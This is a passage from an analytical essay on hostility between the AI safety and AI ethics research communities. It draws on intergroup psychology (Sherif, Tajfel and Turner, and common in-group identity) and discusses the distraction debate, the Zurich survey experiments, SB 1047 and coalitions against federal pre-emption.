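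A smaller loss would create a different problem. Suppose one attack shrinks the fund to 95 and two shrink it to 90. A lone attacker gets 52.25 and its victim 42.75. If the victim attacks back, the shares return to 50% and each side gets 45. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both then end up with 45 instead of the 50 they would have had if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill alone may not be enough to prevent the attacks.

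All this assumes that each community wants as much money as possible. In the table's last row the attacker has lost 6 but is now 8 ahead of the other side. People who care most about being ahead might call that a victory.

### Jobs

Only one person can hold a given post, but competition for jobs is limited because the two communities recruit largely from different disciplines. A department looking for a specialist in the social study of technology, for example, will get few applications from people who work on backdoor attacks. The two communities are more likely to compete for machine learning students, who can write only one thesis each, and for places on company teams.

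Ethics researchers also resent the companies that fired some of them and now spend heavily on alignment. If a company closed its ethics team to pay for an alignment team, the two groups were competing for the same money. If it fired the ethicists because they embarrassed it, and years later hired safety researchers out of a much larger budget, the safety researchers did not displace them. The two cases may look identical to the people who were fired. The looser theory predicts that they will resent the safety community in both cases, while the strict theory predicts resentment only in the first.

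Safety researchers' fear that mockery will cost them jobs is of another kind. It may well produce hostility, but more vacancies wouldn't remove it.

### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Their editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*. A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* published critics who said people worried about AI extinction obsess over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

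According to the distraction argument, attention is limited, and extinction is getting some that should go to bias, surveillance and exploited workers. This is realistic conflict theory applied to attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, more prominence for technology executives, and a focus on future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk does distract from those harms.

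For each effect, one can ask whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it draws attention away from present harms. The link to investment looks weak. ChatGPT made investors enthusiastic about AI, and the rush to build more of it gave people new reasons to fear it, so investment and fear could both have grown without the fear causing the investment. The claim about executives is more plausible, since an executive who warns of catastrophe while resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation might well draw attention away from harms their company is causing now. The same paper acknowledges that the framing can distract if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist, and explicitly plays down current harms. This is a much narrower claim than the one in *Nature*, because it makes the distraction depend on how people talk about extinction. A researcher can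 warn about loss of control without playing down bias.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

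Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be, though not every study used every question.

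As one would expect, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If people can worry only so much, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
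| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses (they had registered 69 in advance). Only the first result, an increase, is clearly distinguishable from zero.

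The one fall, in the second study, just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third study did not reproduce it, despite having more participants and asking each to rate every statement instead of one per category. By a rough calculation from its published figures, the third study's result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. That study had no British participants, so an effect specific to Britain remains possible, but chance seems the more likely explanation.

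In every group in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The extinction statement and the pause letter had been in the news for a year by then, but the public evidently still cared about bias and lost jobs.

A student survey published by AI Safety Fundamentals provides similar but weaker evidence. Drawing attention to AI safety raised support for solving ethics problems, and respondents who worried more about one also tended to worry more about the other. The write-up calls the two causes "memetic allies", a safety community term for ideas that help each other spread.

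People on the safety side were pleased with the Zurich result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". It adds that Hoes can hardly have been biased in favour of the finding, because she had called existential worries "sci-fi doom" on social media. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

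### From public worry to policy influence

The experiments are good evidence about what readers worry about, but much weaker evidence about who gets money or time in parliament. A participant could give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a research council cannot give both communities its whole budget. Similarly, the time a parliamentary committee spends on rogue AI is not available for facial recognition.

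The design also misses one way extinction stories could do damage. A newspaper might run an extinction story in place of one about biased welfare software, and its readers would then never hear about the software. The experiment cannot detect that loss because it compared the existential group, which read five extinction headlines, with a control group that read nothing.

Worry doesn't reliably turn into pressure on governments either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They work at a foundation, a think tank and a campaign agency, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, the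 extinction message has mobilised too little of the public's willingness to act on AI to have used it up.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This distinction is about right. The paper discusses their result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

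According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The warning was about policymakers, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk came up in 2023 in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and at the President's lectern in the European Parliament, so the safety community had certainly gained access. Whether the ethics community lost any depends on what those politicians would otherwise have discussed. It lost a good deal if they would have talked about algorithmic bias, but it may even have gained some if they would have talked about something other than AI, because a minister who has just learned that AI is important is easier to interest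 in its other problems. Counting the hours that a few committees spent on each subject before and after 2023 would help to settle this.

The loss is easier to see on some policy questions. Safety researchers often worry that anyone can misuse a powerful model once its developer has released it openly, while ethics researchers worry about who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify a central disagreement over how much centralised control is justified. However much committee time was available, a law that restricted open release would give some safety researchers what they want and directly harm the interests of people who fear concentrated power.

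The strict theory therefore predicts the most hostility over policy, where some aims are incompatible, and a fair amount over fixed budgets and shared posts. It predicts very little over public concern, which seems to grow for both sides at once. The looser theory predicts hostility over all four goods wherever people believe the other side is taking what should be theirs, and many in the ethics community do believe this.

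### Why so many researchers ignore the other field

Neither version explains well why 95.4% of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified were disengaged from the dispute. Sherif found that conflict ended in avoidance, but the boys he studied avoided each other after days of raids and insults, and they talked about the other group constantly. People who fear losing money to a rival have good reason to know what the rival does and to explain why their own work deserves the money more. Tajfel and Turner also argue that if only perceived conflicts of interest create hostility, groups must first compare their situations. Most of the classified papers contain no such comparison.

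A simpler explanation is that most researchers in one community neither gain nor lose anything because of the other. Someone who studies fairness in lending has her own conferences, reviewers and funders, and her next grant probably doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about rogue AI. Realistic conflict theory predicts little about groups that don't affect each other's interests.

Realistic conflict theory better explains the small minority of confrontational papers. Of these 32 papers, 26 came from the ethics side, and an ethics paper was more than four times as likely to be confrontational as a safety paper (1.48% against 0.34%). One argument in this group is that a focus on future threats obscures harms AI has already caused. This imbalance is what one would expect if the side that feels unfairly deprived of resources criticises the other more. It could also arise because researchers trained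 in critical theory routinely criticise other people's assumptions.

Papers may also be a poor source of evidence, because researchers who lose a grant or a post to the other community are more likely to complain about it to colleagues than in a conference paper. To test the theory properly, someone would have to ask researchers who apply to the same funders as the other community what they think of its members, and compare their answers with those of similar researchers who apply to different funders.

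## Group identity as a source of hostility

Realistic conflict theory does little to explain why people dislike a group that takes nothing from them. In the late 1960s Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, tried to find the least it takes to make people favour one group over another. He planned to start with groups that gave nobody a reason to prefer either, then add rivalry or a shared past until favouritism appeared. It appeared before he had added anything. According to the summary of his first report, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), "the mere fact of division into groups" was apparently enough.

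### Favouring a group that barely exists

*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes Tajfel's procedure. His team asked 14- and 15-year-old boys to guess how many dots they had seen on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then told each boy privately that his answers had placed him in a particular group, such as the overestimators or the Klee group, but they had assigned the groups at random.

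Each boy then divided money between two other boys at a time, knowing them only by a code number and a group name. He could not give himself anything. Each page of his booklet had a row of paired amounts, and he had to pick one pair. The table shows every second pair from one of these rows, for a boy dividing money between a member of his own group and a member of the other.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
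| Own group's member gets | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Other group's member gets | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Total paid out | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 38 | 44 |

A boy who wants the most for his own group should choose 19 points for its member and 25 for the other group's member, which also takes the most money from the experimenters. A boy who wants to be fair should choose 13 each. Only a boy who cares about being ahead has a reason to choose a pair to the left of that, and the leftmost pair, 7 and 1, gives his own group's member 12 fewer points than 19 and 25 would.

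*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports that the total going to both groups had no significant effect on the boys' choices. The amount going to their own group had some effect, but the size of its lead over the other group had the clearest effect. According to Tajfel and Turner, fairness also mattered. But many boys accepted less money for their own group to put it further ahead of the other, like the imaginary attacker in the funding example, who lost 6 and ended up 8 ahead.

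The effect persisted despite several attempts to remove it. Boys might favour people who share their taste in paintings, so Billig and Tajfel told participants that the groups were random, but the participants still discriminated. When Turner let people divide money between themselves and someone else, they kept less if the other person belonged to their own group than if he belonged to the other one, although the group had existed for only minutes.

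Critics replied that the boys had only done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Sorting people into groups and then asking them to hand out money by group is a fairly strong hint about what is expected. Tajfel answered that the hint could just as well have prompted the groups to cooperate to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. Few participants guessed the hypothesis, and those who guessed it didn't always act on it. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves open whether the boys were showing something basic about groups or something they had learned from team sports.

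Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a study of 20 countries by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), which found that people favoured their own group in every country, but to different degrees. They also cite a review of four decades of experiments by Pechar and Kranton (2017). Reminding people of loyalty or competition made the favouritism stronger, and reminding them of equality made it weaker. These findings suggest that favouritism is widespread but that a community's norms can strengthen or weaken it.

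The boys gave their own group more, but this was far milder than holding their noses or burning a flag, and it does not amount to hatred. Tajfel and Turner also distinguish thinking less of another group from being hostile to it. Still, the experiments show that a basis for hostility can exist even where groups have no conflict of interest.

### What people get from belonging to a group

According to Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory, people favour their own group partly because its standing affects how they see themselves. People like to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. They can judge a group only by comparing it with another, so they look for comparisons that favour their own group and try to create some if they can't find any.

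Tajfel and Turner add three conditions. People must think of themselves as members of their group, not just be labeled as members by outsiders. The situation must offer something to compare, and the other group must seem worth comparing with. Most AI researchers probably don't see the other community as worth comparing with. An engineer who never thinks about ethics researchers, for example, gains no self-respect from being better than them. This lack of comparison would explain better than competition does why so many papers don't mention the other community.

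Losing a contest over standing can also feel different from losing one over money. Losers who accept the rules as fair may accept that the winners are better and even think more highly of them, but they have no reason to if they think the winners cheated. Many in the ethics community attribute the safety community's influence to wealthy backers, so they are unlikely to take its success as a sign of merit.

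Tajfel and Turner describe what people do when their group compares badly with another. Some leave the group. An ethics researcher, for example, may retrain and join a company's alignment team, which improves her own position but weakens the group she left. Others stay and change the comparison. In an experiment by Lemaine, children who had received worse materials for building a hut added new constructions around it and wanted these to count in the comparison. People can also reverse the value of a trait, as the slogan "Black is beautiful" did, or compare themselves with a different group. If none of this satisfies them, they may try to overtake the other group directly, which is when Tajfel and Turner expect open conflict.

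Margaret Mitchell's remark that ignoring present harms is a privilege could count as changing the comparison, because it treats the other side's comfortable position as a fault. The remark could also be true. Safety researchers who had been mocked for their worries had reason to do something similar, and could take pride in having seen a danger that respectable people missed.

People fight for a higher rank only if they can imagine having it. Tajfel and Turner give the example of two football clubs that finish first and second. Nobody disputes which did better, but either could win next season, so they remain rivals. People reject a ranking fastest when they see it as both unfair and open to change, and those at the top then become defensive too. The ranking of the AI safety and AI ethics communities has looked very changeable. The ethics side had established conferences when the safety side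 had none, but a few years later ministers were discussing extinction, a central concern of the safety side.

As a conflict between groups intensifies, people also stop distinguishing between members of the other side. Two possible examples are the acronym TESCREAL, which puts seven movements into one word, and the charge, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention, that AI ethics is a community of "AI capability deniers".

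### Why similar groups can be the most hostile

People do not always get on best with the groups most like their own. A group that is nearly the same as another can hardly be better than it in any interesting way, and its members may wonder why it needs to exist. Psychologists call this distinctiveness threat. People respond by exaggerating whatever differences remain, which *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (2004) calls "reactive distinctiveness".

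The evidence that similarity breeds rivalry is mixed. Turner had arts and science students discuss a topic in threes and then rate their own group's work against another's. On some measures they favoured themselves more when the other group studied the same broad subject, arts or science, but under some conditions the effect disappeared or reversed. In *Defining dimensions of distinctiveness* (1998), Jetten and colleagues predicted that rivalry would be greatest at a moderate distance, where two groups are alike enough to compare and different enough to tell apart. *Similarity as a source of differentiation* (2001) reports two studies in which similarity increased favouritism among people strongly attached to their group. By this reasoning, a neighbouring field would bother committed partisans most and researchers who merely publish in their own field least.

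Judith White and Ellen Langer (1999) found that members of a minority tend to be harsh on a similar minority that is closer to the mainstream, which they called horizontal hostility. In an example from this research reported by Harvard Magazine, lesbians and gay men judged an artist's portfolio. Their average score was 5.9 if the artist was lesbian or gay, 5.2 if bisexual and 5.0 if heterosexual. The bisexual artist scored only slightly higher than the heterosexual artist, despite being more similar to the judges. White points out that a study of only one minority and the majority would have missed this.

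In *Horizontal Hostility*, White, Michael Schmitt and Langer later studied how the mainstream affects this hostility. They first found the same pattern among members of minor political parties in Greece. When they then reminded vegetarians and vegans of the meat-eating majority, the vegetarians thought better of the vegans, but the vegans thought worse of the vegetarians. Students at Dartmouth College likewise judged a similar, more mainstream college more harshly when reminded of the mainstream. They judged it more kindly when reminded of a minority identity that the two colleges shared.

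The pattern doesn't always hold. *Horizontal hostility among non-meat eaters* (2015) distinguished people who avoid meat for ethical reasons from those who avoid it for their health. As predicted, ethical vegetarians were relatively hard on health vegetarians. But vegans preferred ethical vegetarians to health vegetarians when nobody had drawn attention to meat-eaters. The theory had not predicted this preference, which may arise because a shared motive matters more than a shared diet.

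Which AI community is closer to the mainstream depends on the setting. Inside the large AI companies it is surely the safety community, so the theory predicts more hostility from the ethics side, which fits the lopsided count of confrontational papers. At a university with a fairness group and nobody working on loss of control, ethics researchers are closer to the mainstream, and the safety side should be more hostile. Nobody has compared the two settings.

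Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence of where the two fields clash. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 12 deal with reward modelling, the safety method for teaching a system what people want, and 10 with moral reasoning. Each topic appears in only about 10% of the disengaged papers. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with robustness against attacks, but none of the confrontational papers do. So the disputes are over human values, which both communities study and could claim as their own. But the same topics are common in papers that try to connect the two fields. People need a shared subject both to argue and to work together, so the figures support the idea that groups compare themselves where they overlap, but they don't show that anyone felt threatened by the overlap.

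### When two groups look like one

Turner later developed self-categorisation theory, which he and his colleagues set out in a 1987 book. The theory deals with when people see a collection of individuals as a group. It uses the metacontrast ratio, which is the average difference between a category's members and outsiders divided by the average difference among the members. The higher the ratio, the more natural the category seems.

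In an invented example, researchers' opinions fall on a scale where a low number means wanting strict control of AI companies and a high number means wanting none. Two safety researchers are at 2 and 6, and two ethics researchers are at 7 and 11. The four gaps between the camps are 5, 9, 1 and 5, which average 5. The gap within each camp is 4, so the ratio of the average gap between camps to the gap within a camp is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 for both. Both labels therefore fit, but only just. The safety researcher at 6 is much closer to the ethics researcher at 7 than to her safety colleague at 2.

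Now add two opponents of regulation, at 24 and 28.

| Category | Average difference from outsiders | Average difference within | Metacontrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 13.5 | 4 | 3.38 |
| Ethics alone | 11 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Safety and ethics merged | 19.5 | 4.67 | 4.18 |

Once the opponents arrive, the merged category fits best, even though nobody has changed their mind. Before then it had no ratio, because nobody was outside it. This may be why appeals to unity tend to fail when only the two sides are present.

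The merged category has the higher ratio for both groups only if the opponents are far enough away. If the opponents stood at 15 and 19, the merged category and safety alone would tie at 2.25. If they were any closer, the ratio would favor a separate label for the safety researchers but still favor the merged one for the ethics researchers, who are nearer to the opponents on this scale. The vegans and vegetarians differed in the same way, as the vegetarians, the more mainstream group, were readier to draw closer. But the ratio can't explain why the vegans became more hostile. That may be partly because an outsider also raises the ratios for the old labels. The ratio for safety alone rises from 1.25 to 3.38, so people have a better reason to merge but also a clearer sense of their old identity.

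The two moderates, at 6 and 7, form the best-fitting category, with a ratio of 12. Going by the ratio alone, they should leave their camps and form their own group, but people seldom do that. Turner's theory allows for this, since a category must also match what people already believe about the groups and be one they are ready to use. A researcher with ten years of colleagues and citations in one camp isn't ready to leave it because of where they fall on a scale.

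The choice of scale matters even more. Suppose it measures how likely people think AI is to escape human control. The ethics researchers might now be at 2 and 6, the opponents of regulation at 7 and 11, and the safety researchers at 24 and 28. The arithmetic is identical, but the merged category with the ratio of 4.18 now combines the ethics researchers and the opponents of regulation. Whether the safety and ethics communities look like natural allies therefore depends on which question people have in mind.

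### One group, two groups or both

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio built a remedy on this idea in the early 1990s. They proposed giving members of two groups a common in-group identity, a wider category in which they see each other as "us". In one of their experiments, two groups of four worked on a problem separately and then met around an eight-sided table. They felt more like one group and showed less favouritism when members of the two groups sat in alternate seats than when each group sat together. In a field experiment at the University of Delaware's football stadium, white fans were more willing to help a black interviewer who wore the home team's hat than one who wore the visitors'.

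These results are impressive for interventions as small as a seating plan and a hat. But they concern strangers who had to get along for only a few minutes, and the fans presumably went back to thinking as before once they got home. Critics doubt that the effect lasts.

Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg (2000) thought that the wider identity could even do harm if it seemed to replace the original one. They had some humanities and mathematics and science students at the University of Queensland think of themselves only as students of the university, some only as members of their faculty area, and others as both. The students showed the most bias when Hornsey and Hogg stressed the university alone, and less when they stressed both identities. This is consistent with distinctiveness threat, in which people who value their group's distinct identity defend it when told that they are really all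 the same. People with a dual identity keep their original group identity within the wider category, so they have less to defend.

Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown proposed another remedy in 1986, in which the groups stay separate, work together and recognise each other's distinct strengths. Each group can then be better at something, so neither has to be better overall. Brown and Wade (1987) found that teams cooperating on a task were less friendly towards each other when their roles were unclear.

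To adopt a common identity, an AI researcher must stop caring much whether she is a "safety person" or an "ethics person". This may be easy for people who publish in both fields, but they are not the ones who quarrel. A dual identity only requires her to add a label, so it is the most promising of the three remedies for people with strong loyalties. However, the best evidence for it comes from students whose faculties had no history of accusations like those of eugenics in the AI dispute.

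Mutual recognition means admitting that the other side knows something important. Safety researchers could defer to ethics researchers on how deployed systems hurt people, and ethics researchers could defer to safety researchers on how a capable system might evade supervision. But an ethics researcher who considers loss of control nearly impossible can't sincerely defer on that question. A smaller concession may be more realistic. According to Bristow and colleagues, some on the ethics side want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Safety researchers can acknowledge this without changing their beliefs about AI.

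A clean division of labour can keep researchers on good terms but also let problems that belong to both fields go unnoticed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe collaborations in which one side handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact.

### Each side as the model of the whole

Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel (1999) identified a further difficulty with any wider identity. People judge another group by the standards of the category that both groups belong to, but they tend to base those standards on their own group, a tendency Mummendey and Wenzel call in-group projection. Each group therefore treats itself as the model for the shared category and sees the other as a defective example of it.

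Sven Waldzus and others (2004) studied bikers, teachers, and Germans from the east and west of the country, and in each case the two subgroups disagreed about how typical each was of the wider group. Such disagreements can reduce sympathy for the other subgroup. In a study of Hurricane Katrina by Dach-Gruschow and Hong (2006), white participants who thought of themselves as "American" were more inclined to blame the victims, many of them black, than those who thought of themselves as "White American" or "European American". This was apparently because many white participants took the wider label, "American", to mean people like themselves.

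A wider label can therefore lead people to see outsiders as deviant members of their own group. Someone who regards AI ethics as a separate subject has no reason to mind that it contains few estimates of catastrophe, but someone who regards it as part of her own field may think its researchers are doing the job badly. Waldzus, Mummendey and colleagues (2003) found a partial remedy. Germans were less inclined to treat their own country as the model of Europe after the researchers had asked them to think about Europe's diversity.

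### Four labels for a shared field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term and call it pragmatic. It offends nobody and leaves both old names in place. But hardly any company claims to build irresponsible AI, so the term also covers most of the people the two communities would like to restrain. Because nearly everyone can adopt the label, it has little metacontrast and probably inspires little loyalty.

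"Sociotechnical safety" means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Safety researchers who use the phrase may intend it as an invitation, since ethics researchers have worked this way for years. But the phrase keeps the safety community's term as the noun and adds the ethics community's as an adjective. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that calls for a sociotechnical approach partly explain why compartmentalised coexistence, in which the fields share topics but keep to their own agendas, is twice as common in safety papers as in ethics papers (2.71% against 1.36%). An ethics researcher could reasonably see such calls as projection, in which her methods become respectable once they count as a kind of safety.

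The label "safe and ethical AI", which an international association uses in its name, comes closest to a dual identity. Neither adjective depends on the other, and members of both communities can find their own concern in it. But the word "and" does not connect the two concerns, so the label suits people who only want to share a name as well as people who want to work together.

The label "pro-human" has the clearest outsiders, because it implies that somebody is against humans. It also illustrates projection. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* uses it for what the magazine sees as an emerging consensus among American states. Its examples should please both communities, and include limits on automated decisions in health care and a duty on developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophe. But the article groups Colorado's law on discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring with "woke"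 laws, and reassures readers that no other state has passed anything so broad. Many in the ethics community would regard that law as a model of protecting humans, yet the article treats it as an awkward exception to the pro-human consensus.

Ethics researchers may also ask which humans "pro-human" refers to, and some safety researchers hope that people will one day become more than human. The term could still work if people use it loosely, as a name for a coalition with many kinds of member. A survey could test whether they do by asking people in each community how typical their own field and the other field are of each umbrella term. If each side rated itself as more typical of a term, that term would probably start arguments about who deserves it.

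### The reply that the disagreement is real

Many people in the dispute think their opponents are wrong about AI, and would be insulted if a psychologist told them they were protecting their self-esteem. In the title of a 2023 forum post, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes described the claim that one AI problem distracts from another as a "thinly-disguised fight over group status". Ethics researchers already resent that kind of dismissal, and social identity theory can easily become another way to avoid answering an argument.

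The two communities disagree about an important question, which is how likely AI is to escape control. Bristow and colleagues trace several other disputes to this one, including how urgent the problem is, who should get resources, which regulations are proportionate, and how far people who warn of the danger deserve the benefit of the doubt. The last dispute shows how an honest disagreement can produce hostility even without group identity. People who find the danger absurd will look for another reason why intelligent people keep warning about it, such as money or vanity. Those who think the danger is obvious will suspect that anyone who denies it is careless or dishonest, and giving both communities an umbrella label does not remove either suspicion.

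Disagreement alone cannot explain all of the hostility between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers differ widely about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, yet they often treat each other as colleagues. Tajfel and Turner distinguish actions that help a group win from gratuitous ones that only make the other side look worse. An argument that deployed systems are too unreliable to take over the world is part of the dispute about risk, even if it annoys people. Gloating over press coverage does nothing to settle that dispute, and group identity explains it better than disagreement does.

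Tajfel and Turner concede that outside the laboratory it is nearly impossible to separate identity from real conflicts of interest, and separating it from real disagreement is no easier. People may also adopt an estimate of the risk because their colleagues hold it, in which case identity has helped to cause the disagreement. A survey could begin to separate the two, because not everyone holds the opinion expected of their camp. Researchers could ask ethics researchers who take loss of control seriously, and safety researchers who give it about the same probability, what they think of each other's community. If the distrust between the communities disappeared in this group, disagreement would be the more likely cause. If the distrust remained, better arguments about the risk would not be enough to reconcile them.

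## Shared goals and the fights over AI regulation

A law is the most obvious goal that the AI safety and AI ethics communities could share. In 2023, the signers of the pause letter and the four researchers who criticized it asked for several of the same rules. But two groups can want the same law without having a superordinate goal in Sherif's sense, which is a goal that both groups want and neither can achieve without the other.

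### What makes a goal superordinate

A superordinate goal is one that both groups want strongly and neither can reach alone. The summer camp experiment suggests two further requirements. The boys had to do something side by side, such as pulling on one rope, and the staff had to keep finding new tasks for them because the goodwill from the first task was gone by supper.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bill has no chance of passing if nobody campaigns for it, a 10% chance if either community campaigns alone, and a 60% chance if both do. If the two campaigns succeeded or failed independently, the bill's chance with both would be only 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%. The higher figure means that the communities together can persuade people whom neither could persuade alone, perhaps because legislators no longer hear that the experts disagree.

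Suppose each community values the law at 100 and a campaign costs 20. Campaigning alone is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is less than the cost. Joining a campaign that the other side is running raises the chance that the law passes by 0.5, which is worth 50. So each side should campaign only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. If *p* is the probability that the other side campaigns, campaigning is worth 10 + 40*p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.25.

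This is easier to solve than a fight over a fixed fund, where each side may do better by attacking whatever the other does, because each side gains by cooperating if it trusts the other enough. How much trust it needs depends on how much it wants the law. A community that values the law at 50 needs to be more than 75% sure that its partner will cooperate, and one that values it below 40 won't take part even if it is certain. The need for a partner can also disappear. If the safety community had a 0.5 chance of getting the law passed alone, the ethics community's help would add only 0.1, and neither side would have much reason to put up with the other.

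The example leaves out whether the two sides ever meet. They could campaign from separate offices, get their 0.6, and learn nothing about each other.

### When joint efforts fail

Even with both communities campaigning, the bill in the example fails four times in ten. In 1977, Stephen Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger reported an experiment on how such failures affect relations between groups. The groups first competed, cooperated or worked independently, and then pairs of groups worked together on a task, where they either succeeded or failed. Groups that succeeded liked each other more, whatever their history. Groups that failed also liked each other more if they had previously cooperated or worked independently. But if they had competed, they liked each other less after failing, presumably because they blamed each other.

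The joint efforts at Robbers Cave to restore the water supply and start the truck succeeded because the staff controlled both outcomes. Nobody can guarantee that a bill will pass, and most bills fail. The AI safety and AI ethics communities also have a history of competition, which made failure harmful in the laboratory experiment. However, groups that compete for an hour in a laboratory are only a rough model for people who have been at odds for years.

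The division of work matters too. In 1983 Jean-Claude Deschamps and Rupert Brown had arts students and science students work towards a common result. The groups ended up on better terms when they had distinct roles than when their roles were similar. In a campaign for a law, safety researchers can specify what a test for dangerous capabilities should involve, while ethics researchers can document what happens to people when a regulator lacks the power to act. On this evidence, the worst arrangement is probably a hearing where both communities have the same role, each sending a professor to explain what the real dangers of AI are.

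### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The bill was meant to prevent mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

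Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it from the start and worked on its text with the legislator. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. The third was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure to use algorithmic risk scores for people awaiting trial, a classic subject of AI ethics. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which appealed to people worried that a few companies would own all the computing hardware.

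A few organisations with different concerns worked together on SB 1047. But much of the ethics community had no strong reason to want the bill, because its main duties had nothing to do with bias, surveillance or labour. Some had reason to dislike it. Mozilla and Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models and employed Margaret Mitchell, raised concerns about its effect on open development.

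Newsom's reason for the veto resembles one an ethics researcher might give. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone was using them for high-stakes decisions or with sensitive data. The ethics community's support might not have saved the bill, since large AI companies were also lobbying hard against it. But Newsom could not have made the same objection to a version that dealt with both kinds of danger.

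The coalition survived the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action went on to sponsor SB 53, a narrower law on transparency, which Newsom signed in September 2025. These organisations had no history of fighting each other, so their continued cooperation fits the 1977 experiment. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how a joint defeat would affect researchers who do have such a history.

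### The vote of 99 to 1

The longest-running candidate for a shared goal is defending state AI laws against federal pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws. Republicans in Washington have repeatedly attempted this since 2025, first with a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In May 2025, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress and a long list of other organisations asked Congress to reject the clause (Demand Progress, 2025). They wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" on other provisions but were united on this one.

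The early names on the list include the digital rights group Access Now, the AI Procurement Lab, the Alphabet Workers Union, a climate group, and unions of actors and teachers. Some are natural allies of the ethics community, but few are research organisations.

Others opposed the ban for different reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He made an argument typical of the safety side, that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that states would have to choose between protecting their residents and getting money for broadband.

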